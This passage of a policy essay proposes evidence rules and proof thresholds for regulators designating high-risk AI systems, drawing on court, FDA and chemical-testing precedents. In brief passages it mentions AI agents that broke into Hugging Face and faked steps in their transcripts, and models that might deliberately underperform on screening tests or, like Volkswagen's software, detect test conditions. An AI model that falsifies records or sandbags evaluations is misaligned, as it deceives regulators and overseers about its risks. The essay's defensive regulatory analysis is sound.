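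Many judges kept treating doubts about an expert's data or methods as questions of weight for the jury. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), an account by the drafting committee's reporter, explains that *Daubert* gave them a basis for this, because it recommends cross-examination for evidence that is "shaky but admissible". Arnold & Porter's *Amended Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023) quotes an appeals court's complaint that some judges had admitted expert testimony "indiscriminately". Since December 2023 the rule has stated that whoever offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. The law firm note RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702* correctly argues that this only restates the old standard, but many courts had not been following that standard.

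The amended rule also requires an expert's opinion to stay within what the method can support. The reporter had wanted an express ban on overstatement, after finding that forensic experts overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases in his digest. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and the committee settled for milder wording, which would still be useful for AI. A developer whose model broke into 2 of 20 practice networks could report that result, but the regulator would disregard the conclusion that the model cannot attack a hospital.

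### Why agencies admit almost everything

Agencies rarely screen evidence in this way. American law lets them receive any evidence in a formal hearing unless it is irrelevant or needlessly repetitive. EU courts apply the principle of free evaluation and judge evidence mainly by its reliability. EU law does exclude late evidence, such as a new calculation that ByteDance first presented in court.

Agencies have sensible reasons to admit studies and weigh them rather than exclude them. *Daubert* protects jurors, who may not be able to tell a sound method from a bad one, while an agency employs people who can. An official would have to read a study closely to exclude it, and by then might as well weigh it. Wrongly excluding a study also gives the company a ground for appeal.

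Free evaluation of evidence works less well when one party supplies nearly the whole file. The authority has to give reasons for its decision, so each weak test the developer submits is another argument to answer. Ten weak tests that agree can look like corroboration, even if they share one flaw. Free evaluation also covers only what is in the file, so it cannot correct for a test the developer left out.

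Strict admissibility rules are safer when the developer has the burden of proof. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold has to argue against the systemic-risk label to avoid it, so the label would stay if the Commission excluded the developer's tests. If the regulator has the burden, excluding the developer's file could leave it without evidence to support a designation. A regulator in that position should be strict only about evidence that favours the developer.

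### How the FDA decides what counts

American medical device rules already work roughly like this. The FDA sorts devices into three classes, and class III, the strictest, requires approval before sale. *21 CFR Part 860* allows manufacturers to submit any form of evidence, but the agency relies only on "valid scientific evidence" to decide whether a device is safe and effective.

The definition is fairly broad. It includes well-controlled trials, partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of significant human experience with a device already on sale, provided that qualified experts could fairly and responsibly draw a conclusion from them. It excludes isolated case reports, random experience, unsubstantiated opinions, and reports without enough detail for a scientific evaluation. The FDA may still use this weaker material to identify a device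 whose safety is questionable, but not to show that a device is safe or effective.

This asymmetry suits AI because developers have little reason to invent evidence of danger for a regulator but good reason to submit weak evidence of safety. Competitors and campaigners could flood the regulator with alarming anecdotes, but the FDA's rule limits this problem because weak reports can only prompt a closer look.

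### Good Laboratory Practice and the Klimisch scores

Industrial Bio-Test, an Illinois company, was one of the largest American laboratories testing chemicals and drugs for their manufacturers. In 1976 an FDA scientist noticed that its results looked too clean. Investigators found invented data and unrecorded animal deaths, and auditors eventually rejected about 70% of the longer studies they examined. A jury convicted three of its former managers of fraud in 1983.

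The FDA responded by publishing rules on Good Laboratory Practice in 1978. A laboratory must write and approve a protocol before a study starts, name one person responsible for it, record every departure from the protocol, and archive the raw data. A quality assurance unit, separate from the staff running the study, checks the work. International guidelines followed in 1981, and regulators in many countries now require them for safety studies.

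These rules make fraud harder, but a laboratory can follow all of them and still run a test too insensitive to detect harm, for example by using too few animals or a species that the chemical barely affects.

In 1997 three toxicologists at the chemical company BASF, led by H.-J. Klimisch, proposed a way to grade studies by reliability. A study scores 1 if it is reliable without restriction, 2 if it is reliable with restrictions, 3 if it is unreliable, and 4 if the report has too little detail to judge. The top score goes mainly to studies that follow an official test guideline, preferably under Good Laboratory Practice. Companies that register chemicals in the EU widely use the scores to grade the studies in their own files.

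University researchers seldom work under Good Laboratory Practice, because it is expensive and suits routine tests better than new ones, so the scores tend to favour company studies. In 2009 John Peterson Myers and colleagues made this complaint about bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. They argued that regulators had relied on a few industry-funded studies over many academic ones that found effects at low doses. One of the industry studies, they said, had used a strain of rat that responds weakly to oestrogen, the hormone bisphenol A imitates. In 2023 EFSA cut its safe daily intake for the chemical by a factor of 20,000, largely because of an academic study of mice. The European Medicines Agency and Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed with EFSA's method, so the matter is not settled, but a strict preference for formal protocols would have given the mouse study little weight.

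CRED, a later scheme for wildlife studies, has 20 specific questions about a study's reliability and 13 about its relevance. An AI regulator would do better to copy CRED than the Klimisch scores. A university team that sends a hiring tool 400 pairs of job applications has no quality assurance unit, but it can answer questions about what it sent, when, and how the tool replied.

### Six conditions for an AI test

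The same ideas suggest six conditions a developer's test should meet before a regulator relies on it to withhold or lift a high-risk label.

| Condition | Reason | Precedent outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixes the plan in advance, including the result that would count as dangerous | It cannot move the pass mark after seeing the score | The FDA's requirements for a well-controlled study |
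| It discloses every run | One clean result chosen from five is weaker evidence than one clean result from a single attempt | EFSA's register of commissioned studies |
| It tests the version that it releases | Further training can add abilities or remove safeguards | The FDA's requirement of a standardised test device |
| It states how hard the testers tried | A clean result means little if they barely tried | The doses and exposure times in a toxicology report |
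| It keeps the raw records | An inspector can compare the summary with what happened | The archives of Good Laboratory Practice |
| An outsider can repeat the test | Repetition exposes both fraud and honest mistakes | *Daubert*'s question about whether anyone can test the method |

Disclosing every run and keeping raw records should be strict requirements. Both are easy and entirely within the developer's control, and without them nobody can check the other four conditions. A monitoring system that the model under test cannot write to should make the records, because agents faked some of the steps in the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

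The other four conditions are more flexible. Testers with a fixed plan should still be free to explore, and if an unplanned experiment uncovers a dangerous ability, the regulator should use that result. Fixing the plan in advance matters for results that show no danger, because the developer could otherwise drop any plan that went badly.

A strict rule on versions would also be impractical, because developers update their models so often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol because customers of different OpenAI products were using different versions under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for biologists that OpenAI trained further from GPT-5.5. It omits results outside biology on the ground that the two models have comparable abilities there. The omission is reasonable if their abilities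 are comparable, and a regulator could ask for a short comparison test to show that they are. The FDA similarly lets a maker show that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one.

Outsiders should have help meeting the condition on versions, because a researcher who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" through an ordinary account in August may not know which version they tested. A developer that wants to dismiss an outside test for using the wrong version should have to identify the version tested and supply the right one.

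Repeating a developer's test is most useful when an outside tester varies the conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory because their software detected the official test and reduced emissions while it ran. Researchers from West Virginia University found higher emissions when they drove the cars on the road.

### How far published reports meet the conditions

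*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most detailed reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria include the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, and whether the developer registered in advance what would change its conclusion. A developer that leaves out details for security reasons can give them to an independent third party, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a clear description of a poor test would score well.

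Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting alternative criteria as one, there are 23 to meet, and 16 of these were at least partly met by at least one report. No single test in the Claude report met more than 11, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 that applied. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion. These reports were among the most detailed of their time, so others were probably worse. All three researchers helped to write the standard, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing.

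The format of a test can greatly affect its results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. It disclosed that it had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, but did not explain how that might affect the scores. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI published its report before SecureBio made this recommendation, but a regulator relying on the report would have seen no progress between the two models, while the outside test showed some.

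Reporting on AI tests in general is even less complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as how much randomness the testers allowed in the model's answers. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers had supplied none.

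That database draws on leaderboards and other public sources and mostly covers ordinary benchmarks, so it can't be used to grade system cards. It does show that results are rarely repeated, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in just over half of the groups. The database also has a field for a plan registered in advance, which nobody had filled in for any benchmark. The field is new, so this is weaker evidence than it seems, but it fits what Reed and colleagues found in the three company reports.

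Developers do better on testing the released version, at least in some cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the same campaign group, gave none of nine developers more than a C+ for risk assessment and failed four of them. Its grades cover how the companies assess risk as well as what they report.

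Most developers could not meet all six conditions now. A regulator could phase them in, beginning with the two strict ones, and meanwhile discount evidence more heavily when it does not meet a condition.

### Which claim the evidence supports

A test can satisfy every condition and still have little to do with the claim the developer wants to prove. Mukundan and colleagues address this with the "validity case", a 2026 proposal for systems that make claims about people. Under it, whoever relies on a system must state each claim that supports a decision, give the evidence for it, say which people and settings it covers, and name the changes that would require a new assessment. Where feasible, the assessor sets the standard of evidence before testing.

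Their worked example is the tool, mentioned earlier, that predicts how long applicants will stay in a job. An employer wants to use it to reject low scorers automatically, and has one study, which shows that the tool predicted well among people already hired. The employer is making three claims:

- The tool can predict how long applicants will stay. The study supports this for people like those already hired, but not yet for everyone who applies.
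- A low score shows a lack of diligence. The study doesn't address this, so the employer must withdraw the claim, including from its guidance to managers and the reasons it gives applicants.
- Rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. The employer would need evidence about the policy itself, perhaps from a trial.

The regulator would therefore admit the same study for part of one claim and disregard it for the other two. This follows the principle in Rule 702 that an opinion must not go beyond what its method supports. The principle also applies to general-purpose models, although the proposal does not cover dangerous abilities. A test on practice networks is evidence of what a model can do, but a developer needs a different test to prove that criminals could not get past the safeguards.

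Mukundan and colleagues propose that when the evidence is too thin, the institution should gather more, narrow its use of the system or hold off on using it. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend its reliance on the system and reconsider past decisions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether assessors would reach consistent conclusions, and that a completed template alone provides no assurance. Reviewers would also need to know the relevant job or field, which makes the method expensive to apply to thousands of systems.

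### Complaints, incidents and whistleblowers

All six conditions concern tests the developer chose to submit. Evidence from others can reveal what the developer left out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible.

The AI Office has opened channels for such evidence. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), anyone may use its complaints tool to report a suspected breach involving a system the office supervises, but must give a name, contact details and a description of what happened. The tool does not take complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. A separate tool lets engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to the company report anonymously and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox.

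The inbox matters because it lets officials question an anonymous informant. An anonymous letter claiming that a company discarded four bad test runs is almost impossible to assess. If officials can write back and ask for the dates of the runs, the name of the test and where the logs are stored, they can request exactly those records from the developer. The regulator can then use the records as evidence without having to decide whether to trust the informant. This works only if the developer has kept its logs, which is another reason to make record-keeping a strict condition.

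Whistleblowers may still be wrong or resentful, or may have seen only part of a project. An engineer who knows about a failed test may not know that a colleague found the test faulty and reran it properly. But the FDA's approach suits such reports because it allows a questionable account to open an inquiry without letting it settle the matter.

The number of complaints about a system depends on how many people use it and how many of them can see the harm. If a widely used hiring tool attracts 40 complaints from 400,000 applicants and a smaller one attracts 10 from 20,000, the smaller tool has five times the complaint rate. Even the rate is a poor measure of harm, since rejected applicants rarely learn how a tool ranked them. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a tool is fair, but a cluster from one age group is a good reason to test it.

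### Trade secrets and the right to reply

Developers often ask regulators to keep their evidence confidential, sometimes with good reason, since a detailed biological test could help someone build a weapon. The regulator can read such evidence without publishing it, but then nobody else can point out its flaws.

Under American device law, the FDA generally may not use a company's trade secrets or confidential commercial information as the basis for moving a device from class III to the less strictly regulated class II. Once the FDA accepts a company's reclassification petition as complete, the data in it lose this protection, and the agency may publish and use them. A company that wants lighter rules based on its data must therefore, in effect, let others see the data. One likely reason is that a class covers a whole type of device, so one company's evidence also loosens the rules for its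 competitors. Evidence about a single AI model would not have that effect.

An AI regulator could adopt a softer version, in which it keeps the evidence confidential but does not remove a high-risk label based on that evidence unless a qualified outsider has examined it and published a conclusion. STREAM's third-party confirmation would meet this condition.

Before an EU authority acts against a developer, it must normally explain its reasons and give the developer at least ten working days to reply. This is difficult when the case rests on a whistleblower, because a detailed accusation may identify the only person who could have made it. In *Dalmine* (2007), a case about a cartel of steel-tube makers, the EU's Court of Justice let the Commission rely on a document from an informant it would not name. British courts have gone further in protecting the accused. In *AF (No 3)*, the House of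 Lords held that a person under a control order, which restricts a suspected terrorist's movements, must learn enough about the allegations to answer them, even if some of the evidence stays secret.

A company facing paperwork has a weaker claim to know the allegations against it than a person under a curfew, but a regulator should still be able to tell a developer the substance of an allegation, such as "you omitted failed runs of this test", without showing it the informant's message. If the allegation is true, the developer's own logs will usually prove it.

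### Silence and refused access

When a developer supplies no evidence or refuses to give testers access, the regulator has to decide whether to draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence would have counted against the developer.

Refusal is evidence only to the extent that developers of dangerous models refuse more often than others. Suppose that a regulator sees a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, that 60% of developers with dangerous models would refuse access, and that 30% of developers with safe ones would, to protect their secrets. After a refusal, the chance rises to

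$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6+0.8\times 0.3}\approx 0.33.$$

These figures are invented, but the result is probably typical because companies have many innocent reasons for secrecy. If both groups refused equally often, a refusal would not be evidence of anything. A safer offer, such as testing on the developer's own premises under a confidentiality agreement, removes most of the innocent reasons and so makes a refusal more informative.

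A law can also hold a refusal to supply evidence against a company to encourage cooperation, regardless of what the refusal proves. Under the device rules printed by the FDA (2012), a manufacturer's failure to supply adequate, valid evidence may support putting its device in class III, the strictest class. Current rules limit this to devices that support or sustain life, are substantially important in preventing harm to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury, which excludes products such as tongue depressors.

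The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar clause. If a company persistently fails to cooperate with an investigation, after a warning and a chance to respond, the Commission may designate it as a gatekeeper on the facts available. Article 52 of the AI Act contains no such clause. The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model for refusing access, but a large company might rather pay the fine than risk a damaging test result. A clause like the one in the Digital Markets Act would remove that option. Adding the FDA's second requirement would keep the clause fair, because the regulator would still need some sign of danger besides the refusal.

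In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU Court of Justice held that the Commission may compel a company to produce facts and documents, even damaging ones, but may not force it to admit an infringement. A regulator could therefore fairly count a developer's refusal to hand over test logs against it, but should infer nothing from a refusal to agree that its model is dangerous.

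## How strong the proof should be, given the cost of each mistake

After deciding which evidence to count, a regulator has to decide how likely danger must be before it applies the high-risk label. A wrongful designation makes the developer of a harmless system pay for duties that protect nobody, while a missed one leaves people exposed to harm that the duties would have reduced. The worse a missed designation is compared with a wrongful one, the less sure the regulator needs to be.

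### A threshold from the two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a system is dangerous, $H$ the harm it will do if it is dangerous and carries no label, $e$ the share of that harm the duties would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the duties. Designation costs $C$ for certain and saves $eH$ with probability $p$, so it is worthwhile if

$$p\,eH > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{eH}.$$

Suppose the duties cost the developer of the hiring tool €200,000, a biased tool would cost older applicants €20 million in lost earnings, and the duties would prevent 25% of that (all invented figures). The threshold is then

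$$\frac{200{,}000}{0.25\times 20{,}000{,}000} = 4\%.$$

A regulator who saw a 5% chance that the tool was biased should designate it, although the tool would probably be harmless.

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | New threshold |
|---|---|
| The harm is €200 million | 0.4% |
| The harm is €2 million | 40% |
| The duties prevent 5% of the harm | 20% |
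| The duties prevent 1% of the harm | 100%, so designation is never worthwhile |
| The regulator soon lifts a wrongful label, so it costs only €50,000 | 1% |

The rows on how much the duties achieve are easy to overlook, but some disputes about the standard of proof are probably about whether the duties work. Two officials may agree about the danger and still want very different amounts of proof because one of them thinks the duties are mostly paperwork.

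The threshold also depends on how easily each mistake can be reversed. If the label is easy to remove, the threshold falls, though removal comes too late for a small developer that has already given up. But if records and complaints would expose a biased hiring tool after one year of a five-year life, the regulator could designate it then. Waiting would risk only a fifth of the harm, so the threshold would rise to 20%. If a general-purpose model helped shut down a hospital, the regulator might have no such chance to limit the harm by acting later.

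For the general-purpose model, $H$ also has to be an average. In an earlier example, a model able to break into hospital networks had a 10% chance of leading to patient harm. If the attack would cost €500 million, $H$ is €50 million. If the duties cost €2 million and prevent 20% of the harm, the threshold is 20%. A regulator that used the full €500 million would set the threshold at 2% and designate far too readily.

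### Where the legal standards fall

In *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, Louis Kaplow (2013) reaches the same kind of rule for decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear power plant. Under his rule, the authority should ban the conduct if the probability of harm times the gain from preventing it exceeds the probability of no harm times the loss from a needless ban. "More likely than not" leaves out the gain and the loss, so it is reliable only when they are about equal.

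Courts adopted the more-likely-than-not standard for lawsuits over money, where it is reasonable to assume that the two possible mistakes are equally serious. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, quotes Justice Harlan's view that wrongly finding for the defendant is no more serious than wrongly finding for the plaintiff. Kaplow argues that a medical rule allowing surgery only for patients who are more than 50% likely to be ill would be "confused, indeed absurd", because the decision also depends on how much the operation would help the sick and harm the healthy.

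For each standard, the table below gives the harm that would justify applying it to the hiring tool. The percentages for the two higher standards are Kaplow's illustrative figures.

| Threshold | Relative cost of the two mistakes | Harm at which it would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | A missed designation costs 24 times as much | €20 million |
| More likely than not, 50% | Equal | €1.6 million |
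| Clear and convincing, 75% | A wrongful designation costs 3 times as much | €1.07 million |
| Beyond reasonable doubt, 95% | A wrongful designation costs 19 times as much | €0.84 million |

If the harm is below €0.8 million, the duties would cost more than they saved even if the tool were known to be biased. The three court standards therefore fit only a narrow range of cases where the harm is barely worth preventing. *Addington* protected the side with more to lose, and the same reasoning supports a lower standard when the people exposed to a system stand to lose more than its developer.

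Some scholars, including Cheng (2013) in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argue that the civil standard requires a party's account to be more likely than the other side's, but not necessarily more than 50% likely. A regulator whose account was 30% likely could then beat a developer whose account was 20% likely. This would loosen the standard, but it would still ignore the cost of each mistake.

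A law can still keep the familiar wording if the claim to be proved includes the 4%, as in the earlier example of a one-in-twenty chance of a serious attack.

### Who should have to move the estimate

The amount of evidence needed to reach 4% depends on the regulator's initial estimate that a tool is biased. If one listed hiring tool in 100 is biased, the regulator needs evidence about four times as likely to come from a biased tool as from a fair one. If one in ten is biased, an untested tool is already above the threshold. It should carry the label by default, and its developer should have to provide evidence that lowers the estimate.

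Whether the label should come off then depends on the quality of the developer's evidence. Of the two tests compared earlier, the developer's missed half of dangerous systems and the outsider's missed a tenth. A clean result from the developer's test would lower the chance of bias from 10% to 5.5%, so the label would stay. A clean result from the outside test would lower it to 1.2%, and the label should come off. Nobody has measured how many listed tools are biased, but an authority could estimate the share by checking tools at random.

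*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by the computer scientists Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, treats the choice of who bears the burden of proof as a choice of statistical test. An auditor can presume that a system complies and look for enough evidence to reject that presumption, or presume that it doesn't comply and look for enough evidence to clear it. Either way, the presumption stands if the evidence is insufficient.

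A New York City law, in effect since 2023, requires an annual independent audit of hiring tools for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. City rules call for enough past data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not specify whether a tool is presumed compliant. If it is, employers have a reason to hand over as little data as they can. A statistical test also cannot confirm the presumption it starts from, so no amount of data would give a fair tool a statistically significant finding that it is unbiased.

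In the earlier test with pairs of job applications, a tool ranked the younger applicant higher in 230 of 400 pairs, which is three standard deviations from chance. If the developer had allowed only 40 pairs, the same bias would have produced 23 of 40, which is less than one standard deviation from chance. An auditor who presumed compliance would then have had to clear the tool.

Now suppose the auditor presumes bias and clears the tool only if the data show, with 95% confidence, that it prefers the younger applicant in less than 55% of pairs. Even a tool that split the pairs exactly evenly would need about 270 pairs to pass, so the developer would want the auditor to have more data. The rule needs a tolerance such as 55% because no sample can prove that the gap is exactly zero.

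### What the formula leaves out

People often disagree about $H$. If estimates for the hiring tool ran from €2 million to €200 million, the threshold could be anywhere between 40% and 0.4%. Working backwards can help here too. A regulator who puts the chance of bias at 10% can calculate that designation pays if the harm exceeds

$$\frac{200{,}000}{0.25\times 0.10} = \text{€8 million},$$

and then needs to decide only whether the harm is above or below that figure.

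The formula also counts every euro equally, regardless of who loses it. The developer pays for compliance, at least at first, while the losses fall on rejected applicants who had no say in the choice of tool. If legislators counted a euro lost by an applicant double, the threshold would halve to 2%. The choice of weights is a political judgement, even when an official applies the formula unweighted.

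A formula that compares the costs of mistakes accounts poorly for violations of rights. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant for being 58, she has suffered discrimination even if she finds a better job the next week and loses no money. Assigning that discrimination a low monetary value would let a developer justify it by the savings on compliance. Legislators can instead decide that a credible threat to certain rights is enough for designation, and use the formula only to choose between duties that protect those rights equally well.

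A low threshold also changes which systems developers build. Kaplow derives the simple rule for cases where the authority only permits or forbids what people already want to do. Where the law influences their choices beforehand, he compares the harmful acts that a lower threshold deters with the harmless ones it discourages. Designation has both effects. For example, a 4% threshold might lead one developer to fix a biased tool before selling it and five others to abandon harmless tools. Counting the biased tools already on sale would not show either effect.

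The threshold works worst for very large harms. If a catastrophe would cost €1 trillion and duties costing €10 million would prevent 1% of it, the threshold is 0.1%. At €100 trillion it is one in 100,000. No test can distinguish a chance of one in 100,000 from one in a billion, so the decision would rest on an invented number, and even an appointment-booking program might be designated high-risk. *Pfizer*'s rule against purely hypothetical risks is a sensible safeguard. The value of $e$ is another, because duties are unlikely to prevent much of a harm that nobody can describe.

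### Testing before deciding

The 4% threshold assumes that the regulator must decide at once. Suppose it can first order an outside test of the hiring tool that costs €10,000, finds 90% of biased tools and raises a false alarm for 5% of fair ones. Catching a biased tool saves €4.8 million after the cost of the duties, and a false alarm wastes €200,000. The test is worth ordering if

$$0.9p\times 4{,}800{,}000 > 0.05(1-p)\times 200{,}000 + 10{,}000,$$

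which holds once $p$ exceeds about 0.5%. Testing first also remains better than immediate designation until $p$ reaches about 27%, when the harm from biased tools that slip through the test outweighs the savings on fair ones. So the regulator should inquire above 0.5% and impose the duties without a test only above 27%. This supports laws that use a low bar to open an inquiry and a higher one to impose duties, as the AI Act's wording does in places.

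However, the right bar for opening an inquiry depends on how much work the inquiry would take. Kaplow points out that sometimes a single witness can settle a case, while at other times investigators would have to search a huge organisation's documents. An authority can test the hiring tool with a few hundred applications, but a thorough test of a general-purpose model may take months, so the authority needs a better reason to start it.

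Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply similar reasoning to tests that the AI Act requires of general-purpose models. The two lead researchers work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. EU law requires any measure to pass three tests, which they translate into questions about an evaluation:

- **Suitable:** does the evaluation reveal enough about the risk? It should be realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the danger and scientifically rigorous.
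- **Necessary:** could a less burdensome evaluation reveal as much? If so, the regulator should require that one.
- **Balanced:** is the burden clearly out of proportion to what the regulator would learn, given the model's risk and the company's size?

A regulator could start with cheap tests. One cybersecurity test, HonestCyberEval, gives the model code with a planted flaw. A model that cannot find the flaw is unlikely to break into real software, while a model that finds it may or may not be dangerous. If 2% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones fail, then for a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous, a failure would lower that chance to 1.2% and a success would raise it only to 29%. After a success, the regulator could require a harder test, such as CyberGym, which covers many more real flaws and costs more to run.

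Cheap screening is safe only if the testers try hard to draw out the model's abilities and the model doesn't deliberately underperform. A model that did would look weak at the first stage and never reach the second. Mougan and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle weighs considerably in favor of continuing to test until the evaluators are confident enough. They also concede that there is not yet a settled way to measure how much an evaluation reveals or to weigh that against its burden.

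### Labels that expire and duties that rise

People remain exposed to the system during a long inquiry. A provisional designation would impose the high-risk duties immediately and lapse after, say, a year unless the regulator confirmed it. A wrongly designated developer would then have to comply for one year instead of several, which justifies a lower standard of proof. But a developer could supply little evidence and wait for the designation to lapse. To discourage this, legislators could pause the one-year period whenever the developer is late in answering a request for records.

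American drug law similarly lets the government put a new substance under the strictest controls for two years, extendable by one, to avoid an imminent hazard. In 2018 the government did this for a family of drugs related to fentanyl. Congress extended the order repeatedly and made it permanent in 2025, so an expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider the decision.

Duties can also rise with the evidence. Each duty has its own cost and its own effect, and therefore its own threshold. Suppose the hiring tool's €200,000 package breaks down like this, with the effects adding up to the 25% assumed before:

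| Duty | Cost | Harm prevented | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the tool and keep records | €4,000 | 2% | 1% |
| Pay for an outside bias test | €36,000 | 9% | 2% |
| All the remaining high-risk duties | €160,000 | 14% | 5.7% |

If a single high-risk label applied at a 4% chance of bias, a tool with a 3% chance would escape two groups of duties worth imposing on it, and a tool with a 5% chance would face a third group that isn't worth imposing. Adding duties in steps as the chance of bias rises would avoid both errors and give developers less to gain from disputing any one threshold. But the law would be more complicated, with more thresholds to dispute, and small developers would find it harder to follow than a single label.

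### Terms that only compliant developers accept

A regulator can also use what the developer knows about its own system. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can set terms that every compliant developer will accept and every non-compliant one will refuse. In their model, the developer knows whether its system complies, but the regulator sees only a limited sample of results from the regulator's tests. The developer pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on those results.

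With a simple pass-or-fail test, a developer that knows its system is bad will stay out if its chance of passing times the value of the market $V$ is no more than the fee $F$. The test can therefore let through at most a share

$$\alpha \le \frac{F}{V}$$

of bad systems. A fee of €50,000 and a market worth €1 million allow a false-pass rate of 5%. If the market is worth €10 million, the same test is an invitation to cheat, because a bad system that passes 5% of the time earns €500,000 on average for a €50,000 fee. The proof should therefore become stricter as the prize grows. But a test so strict that good systems rarely pass would drive their developers away too.

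The idea could apply to hiring tools whose developers claim the exception from the high-risk label. A successful claim saves €200,000. If 10% of biased tools pass the outside test, a non-refundable fee of €20,000 would remove the average profit from a false claim, while the developer of a fair tool with a 95% chance of passing would still gain €170,000 on average. Developers would pay the fee again for each retry, so retesting a biased tool until it passed would not be profitable either.

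Such terms do not always exist. Suppose the law requires a hiring tool to assess at least 70% of applicants correctly in each of two equally large age groups. Tool A gets 96% of younger applicants right and 66% of older ones, and tool B does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that tosses a coin to decide which tool assesses each applicant gets 81% right in both groups and passes, without having built a better tool.

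The regulator cannot stop this by adjusting the licence. The coin-tossing developer's results look exactly like those of an honest tool that scores 81% in both groups, so under any licence both have the same average return, halfway between the returns of A and B. Any licence that lets the honest tool profit therefore also lets A or B profit. Singh and colleagues prove that suitable terms exist if and only if every blend of failing systems also fails and a technical condition about borderline cases holds.

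A rule about a single average meets the condition, because blending two tools with low averages gives another low average. Checklists usually don't, because a blend can pass every requirement even when each of its parts fails at least one. A regulator with a checklist could treat every blend of failing tools as failing, but it would turn away the honest tool that scores 81%. Or it could replace the two age-group requirements with a minimum overall average of 80%, but tool A averages 81% and would pass despite serving older applicants badly.

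The result depends on developers knowing whether their systems comply and acting to maximise their average profit. A developer that had never checked its tool for age bias would pay the fee in good faith. The regulator also has to know roughly how much a developer would gain from a favourable decision. It can estimate what a hiring tool's developer saves by avoiding the duties, but the developer of a leading general-purpose model knows much better than the regulator what an earlier release would earn, and has an incentive to understate it.
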